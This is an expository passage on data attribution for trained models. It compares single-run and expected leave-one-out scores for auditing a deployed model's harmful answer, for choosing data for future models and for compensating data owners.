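A company investigating why its deployed model gave a harmful answer could miss the cause if it averages over other runs. If a document raises the probability of the answer by 10 percentage points in half of all runs and lowers it by 10 in the other half, its expected effect is zero, even though it raised or lowered the probability in the deployed model. This is the best reason to prefer single-run attribution for an audit. In principle, the company can also check a finding by replaying the run without the document.

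Nguyen and colleagues mention a compromise that compares the deployed model with models retrained without a given example, using new random choices. This cannot produce a ranking specific to the deployed model. It subtracts the same deployed model's loss from the average loss after each removal, so it ranks the examples exactly as expected leave-one-out does.

Part of any single-run score reflects chance events that will not recur in a future run. The results from *MathaMAGICal* suggest that chance can account for nearly all of the score for individual blocks of text. Expected effects are therefore the right target for someone buying data for a future model, if they can afford to estimate them. For a large language model, scoring whole sources or types of data in several smaller runs is more realistic than ranking single documents, but the buyer would have to assume that the patterns also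 hold at the larger scale.

Paying data owners for an existing model is harder to classify. If A and B came from different owners, paying by TSLOO would give B's owner about twice as much for the same text, because B happened to come last. Paying by expected leave-one-out would give them equal amounts, which seems fairer, since neither owner chose the order. The argument for TSLOO is that the money came from the model in use, and B changed that model more. More accurate estimates would not settle the question, because the owners would still have to agree on whether luck in the training order should affect their pay.
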